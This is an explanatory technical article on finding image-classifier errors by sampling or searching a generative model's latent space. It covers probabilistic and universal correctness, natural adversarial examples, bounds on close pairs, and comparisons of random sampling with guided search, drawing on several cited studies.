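# Finding image classifier errors by random search through a generative model, and what such a search can prove

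## What it means for an image classifier to be correct

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a list of dog breeds. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and developers usually judge them by counting mistakes on a fixed set of test images. Developers can also test them with a generative model, a second neural network that turns random numbers into images. This model can produce endless images, so a search through them can find mistakes that the fixed set misses. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, used this method to define and estimate what they called the "global correctness" of a classifier. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, objected that random search examines only finitely many images, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. They used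 "global correctness" for a different and stricter claim.

### The classifier and its test set

A classifier is a function C that takes an image, written as a list of d pixel brightnesses, and outputs a class. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so d is 784. MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). Test accuracy is the share of those 10,000 test images on which the output of C matches the label. It estimates the probability that C is right on a new image from the same source, which nobody can compute directly. If the test images are a fair sample, the two numbers will be close.

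That still leaves a lot of room for error. With 256 grey levels per pixel there are 256^784 possible images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of them are random noise, but they still include far more images of legible digits than any test set could contain. An accuracy of 99.8% means twenty mistakes in 10,000 test images, but the classifier could still fail on most steeply slanted 8s if the test set contains few of them. Fijalkow and Gupta compared eight classifiers that all scored above 99% on the MNIST test set and found clear differences between them on generated digits.

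On photographs the drop can be much larger. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to vary captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly", generated images from the new captions, and discarded those in which an object detector could not find the dragonfly. Classifier accuracy fell by about 45%. Their procedure keeps the images that are hardest for a weaker classifier, so the figure is good evidence that many errors exist, but not of how often they would occur in ordinary use.

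Test labels can be wrong as well. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the validation images of ImageNet-1k, the thousand-class photo collection used for the field's most commonly reported accuracy figure. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images had more than one valid label.

### Local robustness

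One way past a finite list of images is to prove something about the surroundings of each image on it. Take an image x of class c and a small number ε. The classifier is locally robust at x if

C(x′) = c for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two images. Under the infinity norm, a common choice, that distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the condition covers every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to 0.1, in any combination. The condition is meant to rule out adversarial examples, which are images with changes that are often too small for people to notice but still change the classifier's output. Mu and Lim point out that such a condition can cover more than 10^200 neighbours of a single MNIST image, so checking each one is infeasible and a guarantee requires proof.

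The property is local because x is fixed first. A proof covers one small box around one image, and researchers repeat it for a finite list of images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, all to at least 99.4% test accuracy, and attempted the proof at 100 test images for each network. At ε = 0.007 the proof succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks, so accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here. Even a network that passed at all 100 images would have a guarantee for only those 100 boxes. Shifting a handwritten digit two pixels to the left takes it out of its box, because pixels at the edge of a stroke change from black to white. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*,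 Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) describe local guarantees as partial because unsafe behaviour can remain in regions that nobody has examined.

Athavale and colleagues verify a wider property, in which any two sufficiently close inputs, anywhere in the input space, get the same class whenever the network is confident about both. This property, which they call global robustness, requires no generative model. It does not guarantee correctness, because a classifier that confidently outputs "3" for every image satisfies it. Specifying that a classifier is correct requires the right answer for each image, and there is no formula for that answer outside the labelled data. Serrano and colleagues ask how anyone would specify, in purely mathematical terms, that a classifier correctly classifies pedestrians. They conclude that it is impossible without something empirical, and they use a generative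 model for this purpose.

### Generators and latent vectors

A generative model makes images with its generator, a function G that takes a list of p numbers, the latent vector z, and outputs an image G(z). The latent space is the set of all such vectors. Usually each entry of z is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) explains how the main families of generative model obtain G.

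In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, developers train the generator alongside a second network, the discriminator, which scores images as real or generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's scores and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator scores its images as real. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and making an image only requires drawing z and computing G(z) in a single pass.

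A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps a real image to a narrow distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder, which maps latent vectors back to images. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that are far from the Gaussian, so that vectors drawn from the Gaussian will decode to sensible images. Sampling uses only the decoder. Strictly speaking, the decoder gives a probability distribution over images for each latent vector z, and we take the mean to get a single image.

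Diffusion models generate images in many small steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it. In the usual training method, developers add known noise to real images and train a network to predict it. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove some of it at each step. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. The sampler in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) adds no fresh noise, so the final image depends only on the initial noise. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also relies on this. With such a sampler, we can treat the whole chain of steps as one function G that maps the initial noise z to an image.

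Testing a classifier C also requires a label for each image. One can train a separate generator G_c for each class c, or give a single generator the class as an extra input. Either way, c is the intended label of every image generated. Connecting the output of G_c to the input of C gives the composed network C(G_c(z)), which maps a latent vector z to a class. If that class differs from c, G_c(z) is a flagged image. A flagged image is a counterexample, meaning a real classifier error, only if people can recognise it and see the intended class in it.

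### Two global claims

With the composed network in hand, one can state a claim about far more images than any test set holds. Probabilistic correctness is the claim that, for every class c,

P[C(G_c(z)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ, where z is a random draw from the Gaussian.

The failure probability for a class c is the chance that the classifier C misclassifies a random image from G_c. Fijalkow and Gupta call C "δ-correct" if this probability is at most δ for every class. A digit classifier that misclassifies 5% of generated 8s and never errs on the other nine digits has an average failure probability of 0.5%, but it is δ-correct only for δ of 0.05 or more.

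Universal correctness is the claim that

C(G_c(z)) = c for every z in a stated region R.

The correctness condition involves no probability and allows no exceptions. Serrano and colleagues wrote their version for a network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marker. Their condition requires the estimate to stay within a fixed tolerance of the true distance for every generator input in the region. A classifier outputs a class instead of a distance, so its condition needs no tolerance.

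A toy case shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose z is a single number, G_8 generates an 8 whose slant grows with z, and the classifier outputs "8" for every z except those in some small set. The table gives the result for four such sets, with δ = 0.01 and R the interval from −3 to 3.

| Values of z where the classifier is wrong | Failure probability | Probabilistic correctness | Universal correctness on R |
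| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 3.98% | fails | fails |
| 2 to 2.1 | 0.49% | holds | fails |
| 2 to 2.001 | 0.005% | holds | fails |
| below −3 or above 3 | 0.27% | holds | holds |

Narrowing the interval where the classifier fails can make the failure probability as small as we like, but the classifier is still not universally correct. Even failing at a single point, which has probability zero, is enough to rule out universal correctness.

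Universal correctness is the stronger claim only if R contains nearly everything the generator is likely to draw. A classifier that errs only beyond ±3 is universally correct on R but can still fail the probabilistic claim with δ = 0.001. With the same bounds, R covers less of what the generator draws as the latent vector gets longer. One Gaussian number falls between −3 and 3 about 99.7% of the time, but 100 independent ones all do so only about 76% of the time. A proof over that box would leave almost a quarter of the generator's images uncovered.

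### Finding, estimating and proving

Each claim requires a different kind of work. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for systems such as cars and aircraft. Falsification searches for one input that makes the system fail. Failure probability estimation tries to work out how likely a failure is. Formal verification, which the survey does not cover, proves that the system is safe under every input. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, divides the subject similarly, presenting sampling methods for falsification and estimation before formal methods.

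The toy classifier errs between 2 and 2.1, so trying z = 2.05 reveals an error and refutes universal correctness on R. That error doesn't refute the probabilistic claim, which allows an error probability of up to 1%. Estimating the actual error probability of 0.49% takes many random draws, and the estimate has a margin of error. Proving that the classifier makes no mistake between −3 and 1.9 requires reasoning about the whole interval at once, since no finite number of draws can cover every point in it. Corso and colleagues likewise note that, for systems that testers can only run and observe, more sampling without a failure raises confidence, but proving that there are no failures could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

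Which claim is useful depends on who chooses the inputs. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that in benign settings it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold, and that requiring zero risk is often unnecessary. Zhao discusses small random changes to an image, but the argument also applies to images from a generator. It fails when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker can choose one from the interval between 2 and 2.1, however rarely random sampling would land there.

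### Both claims depend on the generator

Neither formula includes real images. If G_8 never generates an 8 with an open top loop, no sample from it and no proof about it covers such 8s. In the extreme case, if G_8 returned the same neat 8 for every z, any classifier that classifies that image correctly would be both universally correct and δ-correct with δ = 0 on 8s. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the generator by calling their property correctness "modulo the learned decoder". Fijalkow and Gupta explicitly assume that the generator produces a wide variety of images and that almost all of them are realistic.

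The composed network can also fail because of the generator. If G_8 draws something that looks like a 3 and the classifier outputs "3", the composed network has failed even though the classifier is correct. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) describes three options: trust the classifier and check the generator, trust the generator and check the classifier, or trust neither and check only whether they agree.

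Probabilistic correctness depends on the noise distribution as well as on G. The toy classifier makes errors when z is between 2 and 2.1. With the same generator and classifier, drawing z from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 instead of 1 raises the failure probability from 0.49% to 1.18%, so the classifier is no longer δ-correct for δ = 0.01.

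## Experiments that sample random noise to find misclassified images

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched the latent space of a GAN for classifier errors two years before Fijalkow and Gupta defined δ-correctness. They took one real image at a time and looked for the smallest move in latent space that changed the classifier's output, which does not estimate a failure probability. Fijalkow and Gupta estimated that probability by drawing latent vectors from the whole Gaussian and counting the mistakes. They also ran a local search for pairs of nearby latent vectors with different outputs. These pairs are much weaker evidence than the count, because almost any classifier has them.

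### From a real digit to a latent vector

When an attacker changes pixels directly, the result usually looks like the original digit with faint noise over it. Zhao and colleagues objected that a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive such images, and that the noise explains little about why the output changed. They wanted altered digits that someone might have written, so they changed the latent vector and used a generator trained on handwriting to produce the image, since its outputs mostly look like handwriting. One of their examples is a 5 with a dimmed vertical stroke, which a classifier labels "3".

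The MNIST experiments used a GAN trained on the MNIST training images, with latent vectors of 64 numbers. One generator produced all ten digits, and nothing in its input specified which one. Moving through its latent space can therefore turn a 3 into an 8.

A GAN maps latent vectors to images, but not images to latent vectors. Zhao and colleagues wanted to start from a real image x, so they trained another network, the inverter I, to find a latent vector that would reproduce it. Training penalises two errors. The first is the difference between a real image and the image the generator produces from the inverter's latent vector. The second is the difference between random noise z and the vector the inverter recovers from the image generated from z. This second penalty keeps the inverter's outputs in the part of latent space that the generator was trained on.

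Write z₀ for I(x), the latent vector of the starting image. The objective is then

z* = the latent vector z closest to z₀ such that C(G(z)) ≠ C(x).

Zhao and colleagues call the image G(z*) a natural adversarial example and use the distance from z₀ to z* to measure how hard it was to mislead the classifier on x.

The condition compares two outputs of the classifier and does not use the true label of x, so the method can run on unlabelled images. But if the classifier already gets x wrong, the search can return an image that it gets right. The inverter can also cause a false alarm, because G(z₀) only approximates x. If the classifier assigns G(z₀) to a different class from x, the search will usually stop almost immediately and report a distance near zero. Zhao and colleagues say that the inverter's accuracy matters for searching in the right neighbourhood, and that adjusting z₀ for each image,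 with the generator held fixed, can improve the results.

### Searching outwards in rings

Their simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, goes as follows:

1. Compute z₀ and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors whose lengths lie between r and r + 0.01. Add each one to z₀, generate the image and run the classifier on it.
3. If every output equals C(x), increase r by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
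4. Otherwise, return the image whose latent vector is closest to z₀.

The algorithm uses only the classifier's output class, so it works on models that have no gradients, such as random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). It requires a lot of computation. Reaching a distance of 1.6 takes 160 rings, so the algorithm must generate and classify 800,000 images for one starting digit.

The share of samples that change the classifier's output is not a failure probability, because the samples come from rings around one chosen point rather than from the generator's own Gaussian. Most of the samples that change the output can therefore come from a region that the generator almost never draws from.

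The returned distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Zhao and colleagues note, and in 64 dimensions it can be loose. Suppose the output changes on the far side of a flat boundary. The shortest route runs straight to the boundary, but in 64 dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to that route. Even the best of 5,000 random directions is typically about 65 degrees off. If the boundary is 0.75 away, the search first finds a changed output at a distance of roughly 1.5, about double the true minimum.

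Zhao and colleagues also wrote a faster version, hybrid shrinking search, which ran about four times as fast with similar results. It first samples the whole range of distances from zero to a chosen upper limit. If any sample changes the output, the distance of the closest one becomes the new upper limit and sampling restarts from zero. If none does, the search drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely, with the same number of draws. When the range is narrower than one ring, a second phase moves inwards ring by ring and stops after a set number of consecutive rings in which no sample changes the output. This version can miss the closest point that changes the output, because it may discard the part of the range containing that point when none of the samples happen to find it.

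They describe both algorithms as guaranteed to find an adversarial example, but one may not exist. If a classifier outputs "3" for every image, no image will change its output, and the first algorithm runs forever.

### Latent distance and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues compared two MNIST classifiers, a random forest of five trees with 90.45% test accuracy and LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, with 98.71%. They ran hybrid shrinking search from 100 test images, ten per digit. The mean latent distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, about 15% and 20% of the length of a random latent vector, which has 64 Gaussian entries and a length of about 8. The distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the images, and a sign test gave a probability below 0.0005 that a split this uneven would occur by chance.

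They then varied the classifier more systematically. In networks with one hidden layer, the mean distance followed test accuracy as the layer grew from 2 neurons to 1,024, and again as they lowered the dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random) from 0.9 to zero. Finally, they trained 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data, and plotted mean distance against test accuracy. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and they conclude that the method can evaluate classifiers without labelled data.

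That use is reasonable where labels are scarce, but a number that closely follows test accuracy adds little for a developer who already has a labelled test set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, offer an explanation for why the two go together. They distinguish adversarial examples that a generative model could have produced from those that only pixel changes can reach. On handwritten letters and digits, among other datasets, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one in both ways. As the training set grew and test error fell, attacks through the generative model succeeded less often, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. They interpret a mistake on an image from the generative model as an ordinary generalisation error, because a test set could have contained that kind of image.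 If they are right, the correlation across 80 classifiers is about what one should expect.

The classifier that always outputs "3" has an infinite distance but an accuracy of about 10%, so distance also can't substitute for accuracy in extreme cases. None of this undermines the ranking of ordinary trained networks, but a developer could raise a classifier's distance by making it less responsive to its input, without making it more accurate.

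A more serious problem is that the flagged image may no longer show the original digit. The generator draws all ten digits, so a search that starts from a real 3 will reach a real 8 if it goes far enough. Even with a perfect classifier, the search would return an image of a different digit, correctly classified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves preserve the class. They saw some large moves change it, and point out that this happened with the classifiers that needed much larger changes. That supports using distance for ranking, but it also means that the images flagged for the better classifiers are the least likely to be counterexamples. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with human raters, but did not ask them which digit they saw.

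The same difficulty is easier to see in their experiment with photographs. They trained a second GAN on 64 × 64 pixel images of churches and towers, and a classifier that reached only 71.3% test accuracy on the two classes. To change the output from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. Many people would still call that last image a church, but it now contains a tower, so the classifier's answer is hardly a clear mistake. Because the two classes overlap in ordinary language, a change of output is better evidence of which features the classifier relies on than of whether it is wrong.

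### Counting mistakes on random digits

Fijalkow and Gupta estimate global correctness without a starting image or an inverter. For a class c, they draw z from the Gaussian, generate G_c(z), run the classifier and record whether the output is c. The share of correct outputs over many draws estimates P[C(G_c(z)) = c], the probability in the definition of δ-correctness. The draws are independent and come from the generator's own noise distribution, so this is random sampling in the strict sense, and standard statistics gives the precision of the estimate. The intended class serves as the label, so nobody has to label the images by hand, however many are tested.

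They ran the estimate with two GANs, which they call simple and augmented. The results for their small network, one of the eight classifiers they compared, look like this:

| Source of images | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST test set | 99.79% | 21 |
| Simple GAN | 98.89% | 111 |
| Augmented GAN | 92.82% | 718 |

The error rate is about five times the test-set rate on the simple GAN and about 34 times on the augmented GAN. The classifier is the same in every row, so a figure for "global correctness" is incomplete without the name of the generator.

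δ-correctness applies to each class separately, so overall accuracy gives only a lower limit on δ. If the sample contains equal numbers of the ten digits, the worst digit has an error rate at least as high as the average. Ignoring sampling error, the small network then cannot be δ-correct on the augmented GAN for any δ below 0.0718, and the smallest valid δ could be much larger if the mistakes are concentrated in one or two digits.

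The drop in accuracy has several possible causes. The augmented GAN may draw legible digits in styles that are rare in MNIST, in which case the extra errors are what the method is meant to find. It may also draw more illegible shapes, or 4s that look like 9s. People have to look at the flagged images to tell these causes apart, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

Differences between classifiers' scores on the same GAN are easier to interpret than any single score, because the generator's mistakes lower all eight scores by similar amounts. The amounts are not identical, since one network may by luck output the intended label for illegible scribbles more often than another and so score higher. Still, the eight networks got clearly different scores on generated digits, even though their test-set scores did not distinguish them. The correlation that Zhao and colleagues found came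 from a much wider range of classifiers, including networks with two hidden neurons. Generated images add more information beyond the test set when the classifiers are all nearly perfect on it.

Fijalkow and Gupta released the experiments as notebooks with pre-trained models, so anyone can rerun the estimate with a different classifier or GAN. One notebook takes a random walk through latent space and plots the classifier's confidence for each image.

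### Robust images and close pairs

Fijalkow and Gupta also defined a global form of robustness. Local robustness, with its box of half-width ε around one image, applies to images that somebody has chosen in advance. Their version lets the generator choose. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if

P[C(x′) = C(G(z)) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − G(z)‖ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random draw from the Gaussian and the distance is the infinity norm. In words, when the generator draws a random image, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the classifier's output.

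The part in brackets must hold for every image in a box, so each random draw of z needs its own local proof, with all the computation that involves. The outer probability needs only sampling. If the classifier labels a slanted 8 and every image in its box "3", the 8 counts in favour of (ε, δ)-robustness but against δ-correctness.

Their second definition moves the distance from pixels to latent space. A realistic adversarial example is a pair of latent vectors z and z′ with

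‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε and C(G(z)) ≠ C(G(z′)).

The pair counts as realistic because both images come from the generator. A two-pixel shift moves a digit outside its pixel box but may be a small step in latent space, so a small latent-space ε can cover changes in slant, thickness and position that a pixel box excludes.

Fijalkow and Gupta gave two algorithms for finding such pairs. The black-box version only needs to run the classifier and read its scores. Each class gets a score, and the highest determines the output. The algorithm starts from a random latent vector and takes up to 16 steps. At each step it generates one image in each of ten random directions and uses the scores to pick the best candidate to move to. It succeeds when the output changes. The search tests at most 160 candidates, compared with hundreds of thousands for the ring search. Because it uses the scores to choose each move,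 it is a simple form of guided search. Serrano and colleagues describe the method as random search for counterexamples, which fits the estimate of global correctness better than it fits this algorithm.

The white-box version replaces the ten trial directions with a gradient. The composed network is differentiable, so its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the latent vector alters the scores fastest, and the algorithm steps along it. The text describes gradient ascent, which would add the gradient, but the pseudocode subtracts it. Whether that is a slip depends on the sign of the quantity being differentiated, and the wrong sign would make the search move away from a change of output. The step is the raw gradient, not rescaled to a fixed length, so its size varies. Where the classifier is very confident, its scores barely respond to small changes and the steps may be tiny.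 Near a class boundary, one step may be long enough to overshoot ε.

The black-box algorithm has a similar problem. Its steps are Gaussian and so have no maximum size, and nothing in the pseudocode keeps the final vector within ε of the first. How often the final vector falls outside this limit depends on the step size. With latent vectors of 100 entries and a standard deviation of ε/16 per entry in each step, the total displacement after 16 steps has a standard deviation of ε/4 per entry, and the chance that some entry has moved by more than ε is about 0.6%. If the standard deviation is ε/4 per step, the total has a standard deviation of ε, and some entry has almost certainly moved too far. These calculations ignore the effect of choosing the best direction. An easy fix is to compute ‖z − z′‖ for every pair the search returns and discard the pairs for which it exceeds ε.

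### Close pairs exist for almost any classifier

A pair returned by the search may pass the distance check without containing a misclassified image. The definition compares C(G(z)) with C(G(z′)) without using true labels, so both images may be correctly classified and lie on opposite sides of a real border between digits. A short argument also shows that finding a pair that meets the definition is unsurprising.

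Suppose the composed network gives different outputs at two latent vectors, a and b. The straight line from a to b can be divided by points that are each within ε of the next. If every neighbouring pair of points had the same output, a and b would too. So at least one neighbouring pair has different outputs, which makes it a realistic adversarial example.

This works for every ε above zero, since a smaller ε only means marking more points. It does not require the classifier or the generator to be smooth, or even continuous. All it needs is that small steps can connect any two latent vectors, which is true of any connected latent space, including the full space of p numbers. (A computer stores each number to finite precision, so in practice ε cannot be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers.)

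The argument also gives a search algorithm. Two random latent vectors with 100 entries typically differ by about 4 in the entry where they differ most. If their outputs differ, the search tests the midpoint. The midpoint's output must differ from that of at least one end, so the search keeps the half between the midpoint and that end, then repeats. Nine halvings bring the distance below 0.01. If the generator draws all ten digits, two random vectors will usually have different outputs, so about a dozen runs of the classifier produce a realistic adversarial example for ε = 0.01. The resulting image will often be a blend of two digits that people would also find hard to label.

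In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give a similar proof for classifiers in general. If a classifier has real-valued inputs and at least two outputs, then for every ε some input lies within ε of another input that gets a different output. Their toy example has a single input number and a threshold at about 0.695. The training point 0.7 passes a robustness check for any ε below 0.0054, but the threshold itself fails for every ε. Their conclusion that certifying robustness is futile seems too strong, because a proof about a stated box around a stated image remains true of that box. Their argument does rule out the claim that a useful classifier is robust at every input.

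Whether a close pair reveals an error depends on how the generator handles classes. If one generator draws every digit, even a perfect classifier has close pairs for every ε, because its output must switch from "3" to "8" somewhere. If a separate generator G_8 draws only images that really are 8s, a change of output does reveal a mistake, but a single flagged image already reveals it. As long as the classifier gets at least one other 8 right, the chaining argument then guarantees a pair for every ε, so finding one at a small ε proves nothing more about errors.

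*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that even the number of pairs has a high minimum, which limits how much more counting them can show than finding one. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a region cut off by one flat boundary keeps its points farthest from the edge. Consider a classifier that assigns a tenth of the generator's images to each of ten digits. The best possible region for one digit lies beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, where a tenth of the probability remains. Half of that tenth lies between 1.28 and 1.64. So for any such classifier, at least half of all random latent vectors are within 0.36 of a change of output, and by the same calculation about 89% are within 1. These distances are Euclidean, but the figures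 also hold for the infinity norm, because the largest change to a single entry is never greater than the Euclidean distance.

The bound holds regardless of how smooth the generator is or how accurate the classifier is, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It would also apply to people if they sorted every generated image into ten equally common digits. A high rate of close pairs at ε = 0.36 is therefore a property of Gaussian latent spaces with ten classes, not a reason to distrust a particular network.

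The same theorem implies that, for ten equally common outputs, the average distance from a random latent vector to the nearest change of output is at most 0.47. Zhao and colleagues measured averages of 1.24 and 1.61, about three times as high. Either the search overshot, as searches along random directions in 64 dimensions tend to, or the inverter placed the test digits unusually far from any class boundary, and probably both happened to some extent. LeNet's lead over the random forest could survive a bias that affects both classifiers similarly, but the measured distances are not minimum distances.

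### Making a close pair count as an error

Researchers who define global robustness directly on images have met the same obstacle and found ways around it. Athavale and colleagues note that no non-trivial classifier can give all close inputs the same class, so their definition excludes low-confidence outputs. In their example, a classifier labels a dog photo "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. An earlier definition treated this as a violation. Theirs doesn't, on the grounds that a user who rejects every output below 80% confidence would never act on the "cat" label. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) measures confidence as the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and looks for the smallest gap above which the classifier is robust everywhere. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an "abstain"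 output, and forbids close inputs from getting different outputs only when neither output is "abstain". A network that abstains on every input satisfies this definition, so accuracy still has to be assessed as well.

A confidence threshold would improve the definition of a realistic adversarial example in the same way. On the line from a clear 3 to a clear 8, a well-behaved classifier has low confidence in the middle. The neighbouring points where its output changes would both fall below the threshold, so the chaining argument would no longer produce a violation. A close pair with confident but different outputs would be a real finding, because it would show that at least one output is wrong or that the generator can jump from one digit to another in a tiny step.

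A classifier can be confidently wrong, so Stutz and colleagues include the true label in their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example. An altered image counts only if the classifier gets it wrong and the original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that distribution, so they approximate the condition by training a separate encoder and decoder for each class and limiting how far each latent entry may move. On handwritten characters, the resulting changes include removing the tail of an 8. The approximation sometimes fails, and they point to an irregular "A" that arguably doesn't belong to the real data.

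A later paper, *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), also starts from random latent vectors but adds a check on the label. Its generator takes the class as an input, and the experiments cover MNIST, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. One of its two methods moves each latent vector step by step towards the average latent vector, which tends to make images more typical of their class, and stops when the classifier's output first changes. Two people who see only the image and its intended label then decide whether it is a valid example of that class.

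## Comparisons of random sampling with guided search

The classifier gets most randomly sampled images right. For Fijalkow and Gupta's small network, random sampling from the simple GAN took about 90 draws per flagged image. Guided search uses the classifier's scores or gradients to choose the next latent vector, so that finding an error might take fewer draws. A fair comparison counts queries, each of which generates one image and runs the classifier on it. Researchers have reported gains of up to 75-fold for guided search, but most of them did not run random latent sampling as a baseline, and the 75-fold gain falls below fourfold when every query is counted.

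### Following the gradient

That figure comes from Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder takes the class as an extra input. They tested two classifiers of MNIST digits and two of German traffic signs, which come in 43 classes. For the signs, the latent vector has 16 entries, and the search goes as follows:

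1. Draw each entry of z uniformly between −1 and 1, and set the shift s to zero.
2. Decode z + s, run the classifier and compute the loss L, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the intended class.
3. Add 0.05 · sign(∇L) to s, then clip every entry of s to the range from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. After 20 rounds of steps 2 and 3, decode z + s and classify the result.

Using only the sign of the gradient moves each entry by 0.05 however small the gradient is, and clipping keeps the final vector close to the first. Fijalkow and Gupta's white-box algorithm does neither. Speth and colleagues measured their baseline by switching off the optimisation and classifying the same number of random images. The last column below divides the search's gain by 21, the number of times it runs the classifier for each image it produces.

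| Classifier | Flagged, random | Flagged, gradient search | Gain per image | Gain per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, plain network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 | 3.6 |
| Traffic signs, plain network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 | 1.2 |

On the plain traffic-sign network, random sampling would have found about twice as many flagged images for the same number of queries. The last column slightly understates the search's efficiency, because the search could stop as soon as the output changes instead of always taking 20 steps. But the column also leaves out the time spent computing gradients. Each gradient usually takes about twice as long as running the network forwards, and including that time would cut even the gain on digits to about 1.2. A developer who wants a compact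 set of hard images to rerun on each new version of a classifier may not care about the number of queries, and the gain per image is the right measure for that purpose.

The baseline also depends on how the random vectors are drawn. A vector with 16 entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a typical length of 2.3, while a Gaussian one has a length of about 4, so the baseline stays unusually close to the centre of the latent space. When Speth and colleagues widened the range to ±1.5 (length 3.5), random sampling flagged 18% of images on the plain traffic-sign network, and at ±2 (length 4.6) it flagged 33%. Gaussian draws would probably give a rate between these two. Guided search's gain per image drops from nearly ten to 4.6 at ±1.5 and 2.7 at ±2.

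All these counts treat the class given to the decoder as the right answer, so they include any image that no longer shows the intended sign. Speth and colleagues note that vectors far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images. Failure rates also vary widely by class. The search flagged 1,997 of 2,000 "bicycles crossing" signs but only 2.6% of "no entry" signs. Speth and colleagues suggest that the distinctive design of the "no entry" sign protects it from misclassification. This is plausible, but a decoder that draws bicycles badly at this resolution would produce the same pattern.

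They did run one experiment in which the fault was known. They mislabelled training images with bright edges, retrained the classifier and tested it on 2,000 generated "no passing" signs. About 1,000 had the bright edges that trigger the fault with random sampling, and about 1,200 did with gradient search, a modest improvement. Grouping the hardest images by their latent vectors was more informative. In a classifier with a milder version of the fault, one group of 385 images lay close to the known location of the fault in latent space, and no group from the unaltered classifier did. A developer can look at the centre of such a group to see what the images have in common.

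### Searching by scores alone

Many deployed classifiers give out scores but no gradients. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder by trial and error instead. Their hill-climbing algorithm adds a Gaussian number to one entry of the latent vector, keeps the change if a chosen score improves, and moves on to the next entry. To find classifier errors they used a genetic algorithm, which starts from the latent vector of a real test image and adds noise to make a population of variants. Each variant's score is

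f = ∞ if the classifier's output is unchanged, otherwise the latent distance from the starting image,

and lower is better. The fuller version in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) keeps the ten best variants, splices pairs of them to make children, adds noise, and resets random entries to their starting values. Like Zhao and colleagues' ring search, it looks for the nearest change of output. The difference is that each generation builds on the best variants so far, whereas the rings start afresh from the centre every time.

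Kang and colleagues compared this search with changing pixels directly and with the ordinary test set, but not with random latent vectors, so their results don't give its gain per query over random sampling. They measured how close the images lie to a class boundary by switching off random neurons in the classifier and recording how much its probabilities varied. On MNIST the variation was 0.75 for the searched images and 0.14 for test images. One of their examples could be a 4 or a 9, and an image that ambiguous is a poor candidate for a counterexample, whatever the classifier outputs. A separate human study confirmed that people find such images confusing.

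The search is more convincing as a way to diagnose training problems. Kang and colleagues swapped the labels of a growing share of the 0s and 1s in the training data and recorded how often the search could turn one digit's output into the other's. This success rate rose sooner than the test error rate, which changed only after they had swapped many labels.

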